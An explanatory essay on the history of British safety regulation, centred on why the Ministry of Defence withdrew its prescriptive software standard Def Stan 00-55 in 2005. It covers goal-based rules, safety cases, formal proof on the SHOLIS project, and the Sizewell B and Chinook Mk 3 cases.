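# Why prescriptive software safety standards were withdrawn, and what AI regulation should learn

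## What is the difference between prescribing a method and setting a goal?

A safety regulator can prescribe a specific precaution or set a goal and let others decide how to meet it. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) illustrates the difference with a cliff. A prescriptive rule requires a rail one metre high along the edge, while a goal-based rule requires only that "people shall be prevented from falling over the edge", so the landowner can choose a rail, a fence, a thick hedge or a closed path.

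Britain's Ministry of Defence has tried both prescribing methods and setting goals for software. In 1991, its standard Def Stan 00-55 required suppliers to use mathematical specification and proof. The ministry declared it obsolete in 2005, in favour of a standard that required suppliers to argue and show that their systems were safe, then issued 00-55 again in a different form in 2014. Legislators now face the same choice over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

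A prescriptive rule names the technique, design or activity that a firm must use. A goal-based rule states what the firm must achieve and lets it choose the means, which it must then justify. This duty to justify is the main practical difference. If a rule requires a one-metre rail, an inspector can check it with a tape measure. If the rule only requires a landowner to stop people falling, and the landowner plants a hedge, the inspector has to ask why the landowner thinks it will stop a running child, and has to know enough to judge the answer. The two kinds of rule also assign responsibility differently. If someone climbs over the required rail and falls, the landowner has still complied, and as Penny and colleagues point out, the regulation and whoever wrote it are to blame.

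The justification usually takes the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. *The Development of Safety Legislation* (Cullen, 1996), by the Scottish judge Lord Cullen, explains the purpose of safety cases by comparing disasters. In 1862, the beam of a pumping engine at Hartley Colliery broke and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later, a new law required at least two shafts or outlets for every seam. No missing part was as obvious in the explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant in 1974 or the toxic release at Seveso, Italy, in 1976. Regulations of 1984 instead required manufacturers who used certain dangerous substances to submit a safety case showing that they had identified the major hazards and had adequate controls. Cullen reasoned that major accidents often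 need several things to go wrong together, and that the same combination is unlikely to recur.

In Britain, "safe enough" legally means that risk is as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. In the classic statement of this test, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The owner may stop reducing the risk only when that burden would be grossly disproportionate to the risk, so a precaution is still compulsory if its burden is somewhat greater than the harm it averts. The owner must make this comparison before any accident happens. In court, Cullen adds, the employer must prove that nothing more was reasonably practicable.

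Engineers assign software an integrity level, which sets how demanding the development requirements are, based on the risk the software carries. The usual scale runs from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. For software, a SIL 4 label tells readers what the developers had to do, but it doesn't establish that the finished program is correspondingly reliable.

### Means and ends, narrow and system-wide

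The cliff example doesn't make clear how to classify some common rules, such as a legal limit on emissions or a duty to run a safety management system. A 2018 study of high-hazard industries by the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science and engineering, provides a finer classification. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* sorts rules by whether they require an action (means) or a result (ends), and whether they target one contributor to the harm ("micro") or the whole problem ("macro").

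| | Means: take this action | Ends: reach this result |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow (micro)** | Install a particular type of valve; inspect equipment at a set interval | Keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a set level; show that everyone can leave a building in a set time |
| **System-wide (macro)** | Analyse threats and risks; run a safety management programme; submit a safety case | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards; avoid a transport accident |

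A numerical target is usually a narrow end, because the regulator limits one measurable quantity. A required management system is a system-wide means. The regulator requires managers to study their whole operation, plan against the risks they find and check how the plan is working, but does not specify which risks to look for or which controls to use.

The National Academies also put safety-case regulation and "goal-based regulation" in the same cell. That seems right for the duty to submit a safety case taken alone, even though the cliff rule was plainly about a result. The duty requires a firm to write and defend an argument, which it could do while running a dangerous plant. The classification fits the British regimes less well, because they also require firms to achieve an end, which is to reduce the risk to ALARP.

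The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* warns that people use "prescriptive" and "performance-based" inconsistently and often misleadingly. In the study's map of common usage, "performance-based" appears in two cells, narrow ends and system-wide means. So when two officials both favour performance-based rules, one may want a measured result and the other a management plan.

The line between means and ends can also be thin. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) quotes an American court, which observed in 1988 that requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring lights on the car. The paper replies that infrared equipment may one day be cheaper than lights, and only the rule about seeing would allow it. Until then, though, the two rules have the same effect. Coglianese (2019), in *Designing Safety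 Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, makes the general point that where there is only one way to reach the required end, an ends-based rule gives no more freedom than a means-based one.

### How Britain came to prefer goals

For more than a century, British safety law grew one narrow statute or set of regulations at a time. In 1970 the employment secretary, Barbara Castle, appointed a committee under Lord Robens, chairman of the National Coal Board, to review all of it. About 1,000 people were dying at work each year, and half a million were injured.

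*Safety and Health at Work* (1972), the Robens committee's report, listed too much law as the first defect of the system, which had nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules. The committee thought that so much law encouraged people to see safety as a matter of detailed rules from outside and somebody else's responsibility, and it blamed the resulting apathy for more accidents than any other single cause. Many of the rules were also obsolete. Regulations from 1921 governed a lead-making process that nobody used any more, and there were still rules from 1903 on cutting files by hand. Parliament and the civil service could not update the law fast enough. Ashton (2022), in *Reflections on Robens*, cites the committee's finding that a new regulation took an average of five years to get from first draft to law, and in one case fifteen.

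The committee's most concrete evidence came from a 1966 survey in which factory inspectors watched 140 building sites for six months. They could attribute only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents, or 19 per cent, to clear breaches of regulations. They doubted that extra regulations would have helped with the rest, most of which came from working habits, untidy sites and human error. The survey supports the conclusion that more rules of the same kind would have achieved little, but it is weaker evidence against detailed rules than it appears, because it couldn't count the accidents that existing rules prevented. If everyone had obeyed the rules, and the rules had worked perfectly wherever they applied, none of the recorded accidents would have been attributed to breaches. The Chief Inspector of Factories had written in 1969 that physical safeguards were by then preventing a very large number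 of the accidents they could readily prevent.

The Robens committee called for "a more effectively self-regulating system". The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 then gave every employer a general duty to ensure the safety of employees so far as is reasonably practicable. The Trades Union Congress (TUC) had opened its evidence to the committee by rejecting the replacement of specific requirements with a general duty of care. According to Chris Sirrs, whom Ashton quotes, the committee appears to have quickly dismissed the TUC's case for more inspectors and higher fines.

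Offshore oil largely missed this change. The Department of Energy kept to narrow prescriptive regulations under a 1971 Act. While investigating the fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform where 167 men died in July 1988, Cullen judged that the department's approach had held back offshore safety by "many years", The Independent reported. He concluded that gas condensate leaked after the night shift tried to restart a pump, unaware that a pressure safety valve was missing from its relief line. Both the shift handover and the permit-to-work system, the paperwork meant to stop one job from endangering another, had failed.

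Cullen's report of November 1990, as summarised by Vielvoye (1990) in the *Oil & Gas Journal*, found that the existing regulations imposed solutions where they should have set objectives, and that they lagged behind the technology. They also created a danger that operators would put compliance ahead of safety in the wider sense and reject sound innovations. Department of Energy inspectors had visited the platform in June 1987 and again in June 1988, weeks before the fire, and had missed deficiencies that Cullen called "clear cut and readily ascertainable".

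The type of rule was not the only problem. Cullen also found that the inspectorate was persistently understaffed, and it would have struggled to enforce any rulebook. But he doubted that this type of inspection, which sampled the state of an installation, could ever assess how well a company managed safety. The cause of the leak supports his doubt, because nobody passed on a message at the change of shift, and a rule about valves and pumps does not cover that.

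The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, told Parliament that the new regulations should mainly set goals, though some detailed prescriptive ones would still be necessary (Hansard, 1990). Each operator had to present a safety case covering its management system, its control of major hazards, and the refuge and means of escape on each installation. No new installation could start work until the regulator had accepted its case. The regulator could then prosecute an operator who departed from the procedures it had set out in its case.

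In one respect, the result was less of a break with the old prescriptive regime than the radical shift described by Allison (1995), then head of offshore safety at the Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace regulator. Coglianese, who sat on the National Academies committee, reports that the density of rules in the North Sea is similar to that in the United States, and that regulators in every case the committee studied use all four types. Cullen himself had wanted a mixture, with detailed measures kept for cases where the objective must be reached in one particular way. One example is the strict requirement for emergency shutdown valves on platforms, which came in after the fire.

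The British preference for goals therefore rests mainly on what inquiries concluded from accidents and from an excess of legislation. The National Academies found in 2018 that claims about the merits of each type of regulation were too often anecdotal. *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (Decker, 2018), a review for the British government, also found little systematic empirical work comparing the two approaches. It listed some advantages of detailed rules: firms know what is required of them, regulators have less room for arbitrary decisions, and the regulator's responsibility for the outcome is clearer.

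### Why software is a special case

Robens and Cullen dealt with machinery, chemicals and the people who work with them. Much of this equipment fails because it wears, corrodes or cracks, and engineers can measure how often. They can run a thousand valves, count the failures, and fit a second valve in case the first one sticks.

Software does not wear out. Unless the hardware is faulty, a program fails because of a design mistake that was there from the start, either in the code or in the specification the programmers worked from. Suppose a programmer stores an aircraft's altitude in feet as a 16-bit signed number, which cannot exceed 32,767. The program can work for years on flights below that height, then fail on the first flight above it. A backup computer running the same program will fail at the same moment, and reinstalling the program will not fix the mistake.

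So the regulator needs to know how many such mistakes remain and how likely the system is to run into one, but nobody can count undiscovered mistakes. A rule for safety-critical software must therefore specify what evidence to use instead. Process evidence covers how a system was made and checked, such as who reviewed the design, which methods they used and what records they kept. Product evidence covers how the finished system behaves, as shown by tests, analysis or use.

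A careful team can follow an approved method and still misunderstand what the aircraft needs. Penny and colleagues, who were drafting SW01, a set of goal-based rules for air traffic software, wanted firms to give evidence of how the product behaves instead of "documenting how hard people have tried". They also warned that prescribed methods keep best practice as it was when the methods were written, which is a serious objection in a field that changes as fast as software.

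But they conceded that testing has limits too. They considered it convincing only for claims of up to about 100,000 hours between failures, a little over eleven years of continuous running, and for the most critical functions they expected a second, independent argument. That limit makes the case for prescription stronger in software than at the cliff edge, where anyone can see whether people are still falling. When a dangerous failure should be too rare to show up in any practical test, the way the developers worked may be some of the best evidence available, so a regulator has a reason to prescribe it.

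## What did Def Stan 00-55 require, and could industry do it?

The Ministry of Defence wrote Def Stan 00-55 because it found no suitable standard to adopt. The minister Tim Sainsbury told Parliament on 28 April 1989 that the ministry's policy was to use international standards where it could, but that no adequate standard existed for safety-related software in defence equipment. He added that the International Electrotechnical Commission had begun work on a civilian standard only after the ministry began its own (Hansard, 1989). Earlier that month, an MP had asked whether suppliers would have to use formal methods, which involve specifying software mathematically and proving that a design or program meets the specification. Sainsbury replied that the coming consultation would settle how far these methods would be mandatory (Hansard, 1989).

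The May 1989 draft of Def Stan 00-55 required both formal specification and formal verification for safety-critical software. *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2020) reports that several defence companies tried to persuade the Ministry of Defence to withdraw it. The ministry issued it anyway, as an interim standard, on 5 April 1991. Issue 2, *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (Ministry of Defence, 1997), replaced the interim standard on 1 August 1997 and kept the requirement for formal methods. The ministry declared Issue 2 obsolete on 29 April 2005.

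### What a supplier had to do

The 1991 text came with a companion, Def Stan 00-56, under which the supplier analysed the hazards of the system and graded its software from SIL 1 to SIL 4. Software that could cause a catastrophe went into SIL 4. Most of what 00-55 then required appears in two accounts of a project that followed it, King, Hammond and colleagues (2000), in *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, and Chapman (2000), in *Industrial Experience with SPARK*. The guidance volume of the Ministry of Defence's *The Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment* (1991) covers the rest. At the highest level, the supplier had to:

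- write the specification and the design in a mathematical notation;
- give formal arguments that the design met the specification and that the code met the design;
- analyse the code without running it, to check how information moved through it, how long it took and how much memory it used;
- test the running program as well;
- have a separate team verify the work, and appoint an independent safety auditor;
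- run formal systems for managing safety and quality.

Engineers call the third item static analysis, and it can take little effort. Chapman describes a team on the Lockheed C-130J transport aircraft that spent about 30 person-days on a test rig without finding a simple data-flow error, the kind where a program reads a variable before it has been set. With an analysis tool, it took about an hour to find.

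The standard also ruled out some programming practices. When the American standards agency NIST held a workshop on critical software in January 1991, it asked one of the four working groups to study the "forbidden practices" of 00-55 (Wallace, Kuhn and Cherniavsky, 1991, *Proceedings of the Workshop on High Integrity Software*). The Americans gave their own session a milder name, "controlled and encouraged practices". A programming feature is usually banned because it makes the program's behaviour hard to predict. The designers of SPARK, a restricted version of the Ada programming language, left out recursion (routines that call themselves), pointers and concurrent tasks for the same reason. If a routine can call itself any number of times, for example, an engineer may be unable to calculate how much memory it will need.

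Issue 2, published in 1997, added a software safety case. Besides working through the list, a supplier now had to argue from objective evidence that the software met its safety requirements. Even the 1991 rules were not purely prescriptive, since how much they required depended on a hazard analysis. But 00-55 still counted as prescriptive because it also specified which evidence the supplier had to produce.

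### A specification and a proof in miniature

Suppose a ship's computer must warn the crew when the wind is too strong for a helicopter to land. Let *w* be the wind speed and *L* the limit, both in whole knots, and let *A* be true when the alarm is on. A formal specification of the warning is:

*A* is true if and only if *w* > *L*.

This is a postcondition, a statement that must be true after the routine has run. A precondition is a statement assumed to be true before it runs, for instance that both numbers lie between 0 and 100.

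Now suppose the programmer writes: if *w* ≥ *L*, switch the alarm on; otherwise switch it off. A tool can work backwards from the postcondition through each branch of the code and produce statements that must be true if the code is right. These are the proof obligations:

- For the branch that switches the alarm on: if *w* ≥ *L*, then *w* > *L*.
- For the branch that switches it off: if *w* < *L*, then *w* is not greater than *L*.

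The obligation for the "off" branch is true. The one for the "on" branch is false when *w* equals *L*, so nobody can prove it. The programmer learns from this that the alarm will sound when the wind is exactly at the limit. A tester who tried winds of 20 and 40 knots against a limit of 30 would have seen nothing wrong. If the programmer changes ≥ to >, both obligations become provable, and the proof covers every wind speed and every limit.

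But if the navy had wanted the alarm to sound at the limit, the specification was wrong, and the proof would have led the programmer to break correct code.

Engineers can also prove that a program will never crash in certain ways. For example, a program might average two numbers by calculating (*a* + *b*)/2. If both are 20,000, the average fits in a 16-bit signed number but the sum, 40,000, does not. The tool therefore requires a proof that *a* + *b* never exceeds 32,767.

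Some proofs can be done from the specification alone. Suppose the specification requires that pressing a button raises the limit by one knot, and that the limit never exceeds 100 knots. An engineer who tries to prove that the button always works will get stuck at 100 knots, where the two requirements contradict each other. Someone then has to decide what the button should do there, ideally before a programmer writes code based on a guess.

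### The objections

Many suppliers thought this level of formality unrealistic with the technology of the day. Amey (2004), in *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully*, recalled that when the interim standard was launched at the government's research establishment in Malvern, one company representative after another said it "wouldn't work, couldn't be made to work and shouldn't even be tried". Chapman recalls two common complaints, that proof required a doctorate in mathematics and that there were no effective tools for it. Some critics also held that the expense severely limited the methods' usefulness, according to Barroca and McDermid in *formal methods use and relevance for the development of safety*, who suspected each camp of exaggerating what the other believed. By 1991, according to *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*, the standard had become an important forum for the hopes and fears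 of people who worked on safety-critical software.

Amey replied that the critics at Malvern had offered no other way to improve software. He also doubted that they had weighed the evidence, because the same industry adopted fashionable design methods without analysing their merits. His explanation was that managers take advice on new techniques from their best engineers, whose reputations depend on coping with the old ones.

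That is a theory about motives, and the objections could be right whatever the motives were. They had some force in 1991, because the ministry was requiring a combination of techniques that, as far as anyone seems to know, no supplier had yet used together throughout a complete project.

Some of the later resistance had little to do with feasibility. Martyn Thomas, Jones's co-author and a founder of the software company Praxis, sat in on a meeting about a new control system at NATS, the British air traffic service. Someone objected that if NATS included formal proofs in the safety evidence it gave its regulator, the regulator might always want evidence that strong from then on. Jones and Thomas also report that major European companies have repeatedly blocked attempts to make formal methods mandatory rather than recommended for SIL 4 software in IEC 61508, the international standard that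 grew out of the civilian work Sainsbury had mentioned.

### SHOLIS, the first project under the 1991 rules

The ministry made the 1991 interim standard mandatory for the Ship Helicopter Operating Limits Information System, or SHOLIS. The system compares readings from a ship's sensors with stored limits for each type of helicopter and manoeuvre, and warns the crew on the bridge and the flight deck when conditions go outside those limits. Praxis wrote the software as a subcontractor, on a project that started in 1993 and took 19 person-years. King and colleagues believe it was the first project completed under the interim standard.

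The team turned more than 4,000 statements of requirements in English into a specification of about 300 pages, written partly in Z, a notation based on set theory and logic. The finished program had about 27,000 lines of Ada declarations and statements, plus 20,000 lines of annotations that existed only for the proofs, and one routine had a postcondition 315 lines long.

Two engineers carried out about 150 proofs on the specification and design, largely by hand, writing out the main steps but not every detail. These proofs filled some 500 pages. For the code, a tool generated about 9,000 proof obligations. Some 3,100 concerned what the program should do, including its safety properties, and 5,900 concerned run-time errors such as overflow and division by zero. Software proved 6,800 automatically, and the engineers dealt with the rest, nearly all with an interactive proof checker. They proved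 the whole program free of these run-time errors, but proved only the SIL 4 code against its specification.

In *systemsafety Digest, Vol 44, Issue 32*, Chapman (2016) recalled that in 1996 he waited overnight or for whole weekends while the prover worked through the larger routines on a machine he thought the entire company shared. By 2016, re-proving the whole system took a few minutes.

The team counted about 330 faults and recorded the phase in which each was found. The percentages below come from *Fault Breakdown*, a summary of the project's results. The last column converts them into faults per person-day, assuming 220 working days a year, and leaves out phases whose main purpose wasn't finding faults.

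| Phase, roughly in order | Faults found (%) | Effort (%) | Faults per person-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 3.25 | 5 | – |
| Proof on the specification and design (Z) | 16 | 2.5 | 0.51 |
| High-level design | 1.5 | 2 | – |
| Detailed design, coding and informal testing | 26.25 | 17 | – |
| Unit testing (one routine at a time) | 15.75 | 25 | 0.05 |
| Integration testing | 1.25 | 1 | 0.10 |
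| Proof on the code | 5.25 | 4.5 | 0.09 |
| System validation testing | 21.5 | 9.5 | 0.18 |
| Acceptance testing | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0.07 |
| Other, such as management and training | 8 | 32 | – |

The Z proofs found nearly three times as many faults per day of work as system validation testing, and ten times as many as unit testing. Testing still found more faults in total, about 40 per cent across its four phases compared with 21 per cent for the two kinds of proof, but it took 37 per cent of the effort compared with 7 per cent for proof.

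The order of the work affects these rates. The Z proofs came first, when there were most faults left to find, and King and colleagues accept that this may be one reason the Z proofs did so well. The code proofs were at a disadvantage because much of the unit testing was already complete. The team checked a sample of the faults found in unit testing and confirmed that the code proofs would have exposed those too.

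The Z specification allows a fairer comparison, because two groups worked on it at the same time and with similar amounts of effort. The developers and an independent team had already reviewed it. The proof engineers then found 50 faults in it, while the independent team, which went through it systematically to write about 300 pages of system test cases, found four.

King and colleagues think the proof engineers did better because they had to understand the specification in greater depth. In ten of the faults they classify, the proof had not failed, but the engineer noticed while working through it that the specification described the wrong behaviour or did not state what should happen to some variable. So part of the benefit came from very careful reading, and another exercise that required it might have found some of the same faults.

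Proof also missed some faults. The faults found in system validation often came from the requirements themselves or from mistakes in translating them into Z. Unit testing exposed faults in two small but critical calculations, where the proof tools could not reason precisely about rounding. The compiler's optimiser had a bug, so the team switched it off. Z cannot express one requirement Amey mentions, that the system keep working while someone replaces its circuit boards, and this requirement caused trouble as late as acceptance testing.

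However, the engineers working on the code proofs found a path through the program that broke one of the conditions its safety depended on. Once they understood it, a developer went to the test installation, pressed a few buttons, and put the system into a clearly invalid state.

### How far to trust the SHOLIS results

SHOLIS was a commercial project, and no second team built the same system without proof. King and colleagues say that 330 faults from one project are too few to be conclusive. They also hadn't managed a serious analysis of severity, so the table counts a trivial fault the same as one that would have silenced the alarm. *The Value of Verification*, the first account of the project by King, Hammond and colleagues, counted any error that required a change, even a clerical one. The 2000 paper counts only errors that could have led to a fault in the delivered system. The percentages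 barely differ between the two papers, so clerical slips probably don't explain the ranking.

In *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects*, a mailing-list discussion of the figures, one participant asked whether "efficiency" meant finding the most faults for a given effort or having the best chance of finding them all. The second matters more for safety, and the table can't show it. Amey reports no errors in sea trials or early deployment, which is encouraging, but he doesn't say how many hours of use that covers.

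Almost all of this evidence comes from Praxis. Three of the four people who wrote the SHOLIS papers worked there, as did Chapman and Amey, and the company owned the SPARK tools. An outside check would have helped, but the customer never inspected any of the proofs. A separate team inside Praxis reviewed a sample of the Z proofs and found only typing errors. If a standard requires proofs in order to give the buyer evidence, someone on the buyer's side should read them.

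With those reservations, SHOLIS shows that the claim that the standard was impossible to follow was wrong. It is much less clear whether an ordinary supplier could have followed it. Chapman says that the work needed only the qualifications expected of any engineer in a safety-critical field. But the four people who did the proofs on SHOLIS were experienced mathematicians and software engineers who had worked with formal methods for several years, though only one had used the SPARK proof tools before. Jones and Thomas describe Praxis's use of these methods to specify whole systems as unusual, perhaps unique. The company could teach a computer science graduate to start reading Z in a five-day course, but learning to write it well took time on a project with people who already could.

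This expertise also kept the effort of proof low. The 7 per cent figure excludes writing the specification in Z, reasonably, because Praxis would have done that anyway. A supplier new to Z would have had to count the specification, the training and its early mistakes. SHOLIS also suited proof because it was a single program running on a single processor. King and colleagues did not believe they could have achieved as much on a heavily distributed system.

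Some suppliers could get a good part of the benefit without formal proof. On the C-130J, Lockheed's engineers used only SPARK's basic flow analysis before testing, and the company reported spending 80 per cent less than it had budgeted for one especially expensive kind of test. Chapman partly credits Lockheed's mature processes and formal requirements. Still, the result weakens the case for making every supplier of the most critical software use the full set of methods.

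### When the proof came last

The engineers on SHOLIS wrote a formal specification before they wrote the code. For Sizewell B, the first British nuclear reactor with a programmable primary protection system, the American company Westinghouse developed the system's software, about 100,000 lines, without a formal specification. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, a civil regulator that was not applying 00-55, then decided that the software needed formal verification.

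The work ran from January 1989 to 1993. A team in Britain translated two specification documents into mathematics by hand and wrote a program to convert the code into a form their analysis tool could read. They had to derive each component's preconditions and postconditions from the code itself. This is a weaker starting point than an independent specification because it is easy to mistake what the code does for what it should do.

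The team grew to more than 80 people and the project cost £7 million. Proof on SHOLIS had taken about 16 months of one person's time. The Sizewell program was several times larger, which must explain some of the gap. But a 1995 review by the operator, Nuclear Electric, attributed the high cost largely to the manual translation. It recommended that future projects consider the review process during design wherever possible.

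Chapman describes a SIL 4 control system project that went worse. The developers chose SPARK to satisfy the regulatory requirements, but used a tool that generated ordinary code from design diagrams, planning to convert it to SPARK after testing. They reported rapid progress at first. But the generated code turned out to keep all its data at one global level, which made it hard to analyse in parts, and some of it broke SPARK's rules. The developers had to change the code late in the project. The integrated system did not meet its requirements, and its scope was under review when Chapman wrote.

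Both projects eventually had to produce the evidence, and doing so would have been easier at the start. A regulator who asks only for evidence about the finished program lets the supplier postpone that work until it is most expensive. 00-55 did not allow this, because it required formal specification as part of development.

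## Why was Def Stan 00-55 withdrawn in 2005?

In January 2005 the Ministry of Defence released a replacement for Def Stan 00-55, Issue 3 of the companion standard Def Stan 00-56, and on 29 April it declared 00-55 obsolete. Issue 3 is dated 17 December 2004, according to the issue that followed it, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (Ministry of Defence, 2007). Jolliffe (2014) recalls in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* that 00-56 was expected to provide the guidance on developing and buying safety-related software.

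After the withdrawal, the ministry no longer required formal methods, but a supplier could still write a formal specification, prove the code against it and offer the proofs as evidence. Ten years later, the military's aviation regulator proposed that developers of systems built under Issue 2 of 00-55 could keep using that issue when they adapted the software for a new purpose, provided they still met its requirements (MAA, 2015).

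### What the ministry said, and what others said

In *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, Hamilton (2005) explained the revision to an Australian workshop. Hamilton identified flexibility as the benefit of no longer mandating specific processes, especially for systems that use commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) components, which the supplier buys ready-made.

Suppose a supplier wants to fit an American display unit in a British helicopter. 00-55 required a formal specification as part of development, but the American firm finished its code years ago. The supplier could pay a team to reconstruct the specification, as happened at Sizewell B for £7 million, or commission a new display unit. A goal-based standard also lets the supplier argue from different evidence, such as a long service record in similar aircraft, that the unit is safe enough.

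The ministry had been moving this way for some years. Penny and colleagues mention a 1999 ministry policy paper on off-the-shelf software that took a similar approach, based on claims, arguments and evidence, though nobody had yet written detailed guidance on applying it. So bought-in software is the best candidate for the ministry's own reason at the time.

There was also less need for a military standard than in 1989. Sainsbury had justified 00-55 by the lack of an adequate international standard, and by 2005 IEC 61508 was a candidate. The ministry's manual for its procurement teams, ASEMS Online's *Safety Requirements and Contracts* (2022), prefers European Union civil standards, followed by international and British civil standards, then NATO agreements, and lastly the ministry's own Defence Standards. This reason for the withdrawal is only an inference, but it follows directly from the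 policy that Sainsbury described.

In the manual, the ministry also argues against prescription in general. It says its philosophy has moved away from "tell me how to do it" and towards telling suppliers what to achieve. Like Cullen, it complains that prescriptive standards lag behind technology and that firms can settle for compliance. It adds that readers can lose sight of why a requirement exists, and that the rules often take no account of human error. These are the ministry's own views, but they were published seventeen years after the withdrawal and concern safety standards of every kind, so they can't establish why 00-55 was withdrawn in 2005.

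Writers outside the ministry also complain that standards age. In *Moving Towards Goal-Based Safety Management*, Becht writes from the railway signalling industry that a standard can take up to ten years to update, and that technology that is new when a project starts can be out of date before it enters service. Becht accepts that following established practice works well in stable fields with long experience, including signalling, and objects to it mainly for software.

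Some of this applies to 00-55, which the ministry had last revised in 1997. But proof, the requirement that suppliers had resisted most, became easier to meet over time, as faster computers cut the time needed to re-run the SHOLIS proofs. If the ministry had mandated proof too early, waiting would have helped more than withdrawing the standard.

Penny and colleagues' argument that a prescriptive rule shifts the blame for an accident to whoever wrote it applies less well to defence. They were writing about air traffic services, where the regulator and the service provider are separate. The ministry was writing rules for equipment that it would own and its own forces would use. Under its manual, the ministry keeps corporate responsibility for safety, and only the ministry can decide how much risk to tolerate in return for a military capability. Having to write a safety argument may well make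 a supplier think harder about safety, but the ministry is still responsible for the equipment.

A goal-based standard makes certifiers responsible for exercising judgement, but Becht expects most of them to pass that judgement on to an independent safety assessor.

Penny and colleagues add two commercial reasons against prescription. International agreements and European law aimed at open markets, so a government's overly restrictive rules might look like a trade barrier. Prescription could also affect the price and quality of what suppliers offered. Both points are plausible for defence, where many suppliers are foreign, but Penny and colleagues were writing about civil air traffic equipment in 2001. We can only guess that the ministry reasoned the same way four years later.

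### Standards that disagree

In *Software Safety Arguments*, Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, then at the University of York, write that engineers show software is fit for use mainly by appealing to a standard, and that most standards list processes for each integrity level. An appeal to the standard is therefore only as good as the link between those processes and a safe product. McDermid and Kelly later worked on software guidance for the ministry.

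Becht, citing McDermid's 2001 work, adds that the usual design practices aim at reliability and quality more than at safety. For example, a cockpit display might run for ten years without a software crash and still mislead the pilot every time the aircraft banks steeply, because the specification left out steep banking.

The ministry could not answer suppliers' complaints by pointing to a consensus on which processes produce safe software, because the standards of the time differed on formal methods, the most demanding technique. 00-55 required them for the most critical software. The international standard, IEC 61508, recommends them at SIL 4, its top level, and lets a supplier who omits a highly recommended technique justify the omission to the assessor. A company could therefore meet IEC 61508 at SIL 4 without proving anything about its program, then fail 00-55 with the same program.

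Becht calls IEC 61508 very prescriptive even without the mandate that large European companies had blocked, and wants its committee to remove the technology-dependent requirements from the software part. Becht has a point, because the standard gives suppliers a long list of techniques to work through at each level, although it leaves the most demanding one open to negotiation.

This compromise gives a supplier that uses bought-in software a way to comply, and still lets the assessor ask why there is no proof. Its value depends on how often assessors reject poor explanations. The companies that opposed the mandate evidently saw a large practical difference between "recommended" and "required", which suggests they expected to be able to avoid a recommendation by offering an explanation.

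Moving to goals doesn't resolve the disagreement either. Penny and colleagues point out that a firm free to choose its methods can claim compliance with any of the many standards in use, each written for a different industry with its own laws and supply chains. The regulator then has to make sure that they all provide equal assurance. Someone still has to decide whether proofs are worth more than test results, and under a goal-based rule they have to decide it for each project.

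The ministry is unlikely to have had good evidence in 2005 to settle whether goal-based standards were better than prescriptive ones. Seven years later, Rae and McDermid (2012), in *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, asked whether the preference for goals over prescription had an empirical basis or came down to each side's assumptions. They reached no definitive conclusion, though they suggested how researchers might find the evidence.

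### The Chinook Mk 3

While 00-55 was in force, the ministry bought eight helicopters that it could not show were safe to fly. In 1995 it ordered 14 Chinooks from Boeing. Six were a standard model and flew satisfactorily from delivery. The other eight, for special forces, were to be Mk 3s, with longer range, night-vision sensors and better navigation. The National Audit Office, the government's spending auditor, gives the main dates and costs in *Battlefield Helicopters* (2004) and *Ministry of Defence: Chinook Mk3 Helicopters* (2008).

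| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1995 | The ministry decides to buy eight Mk 3s for £259 million, and expects them in service in November 1998 |
| December 2001 | The ministry has accepted all eight from Boeing, but cannot put any of them into service |
| April 2004 | The auditors report that a usable aircraft will cost about £127 million more and will not be ready before mid-2007 |
| March 2007 | The ministry needs more helicopters in Afghanistan, so it cancels its technical solution, "Fix to Field", and decides to convert the aircraft to the simpler Mk 2 standard |
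| December 2007 | The ministry places the main contract for the conversion |
| 2008 | The auditors put the total cost at about £422 million |

The trouble began when the displays for the weather radar and other new systems would not fit in the cockpit. The Royal Netherlands Air Force had Chinooks with a fully digital cockpit, but the ministry could not afford that within the programme's budget. It settled for a hybrid cockpit that no other Chinook had, with old analogue instruments and new digital displays.

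The hybrid cockpit depended on software, but the contract did not require anyone to analyse the avionics code and documentation to British defence standards. The ministry therefore could not show that the flight instruments met those standards. The auditors did not report any fault in the software, only that this evidence was missing. Until the ministry had the evidence, pilots could fly the Mk 3 only above 500 feet and clear of cloud, where they could steer by sight without relying on the displays. These restrictions allowed only limited trials.

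The ministry had left the analysis out because it expected to base its safety case on the similarity between the Mk 3's displays and the Dutch ones they were modelled on. This is the sort of argument that a goal-based standard invites. It failed because the hybrid cockpit differed from the Dutch one in the respects that mattered. By the time the ministry accepted this, it had signed the contract.

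The evidence was hard to produce afterwards. By 2004 one of the main avionics contractors had said it would allow access to some software data. But the analysis would be slow and expensive and might not succeed, because the older code did not suit the techniques for checking the robustness of its design. The Public Accounts Committee, in UK Parliament's *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009), blamed an ill-defined contract that prevented easy access to the source code. Its chairman, Edward Leigh, called the decision to buy the aircraft without securing that access "appalling".

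Most of the fault therefore lay in the contract. A version of 00-55 was in force from the order to the delivery, but the ministry did not write the analysis into the contract. The contract also specified only 32 of the 100 elements that the ministry had listed as essential. Another 23 came with any Chinook, but the aircraft lacked the remaining 45, and for most of those the ministry could find no record of why it had left them out.

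The case still partly supports the critics of 00-55. Full compliance with the standard would probably have required rewriting the display software, at a price that might have ended the project. But the ministry would have learned the price before it signed, and could have chosen to pay it or to order eight more of the standard model.

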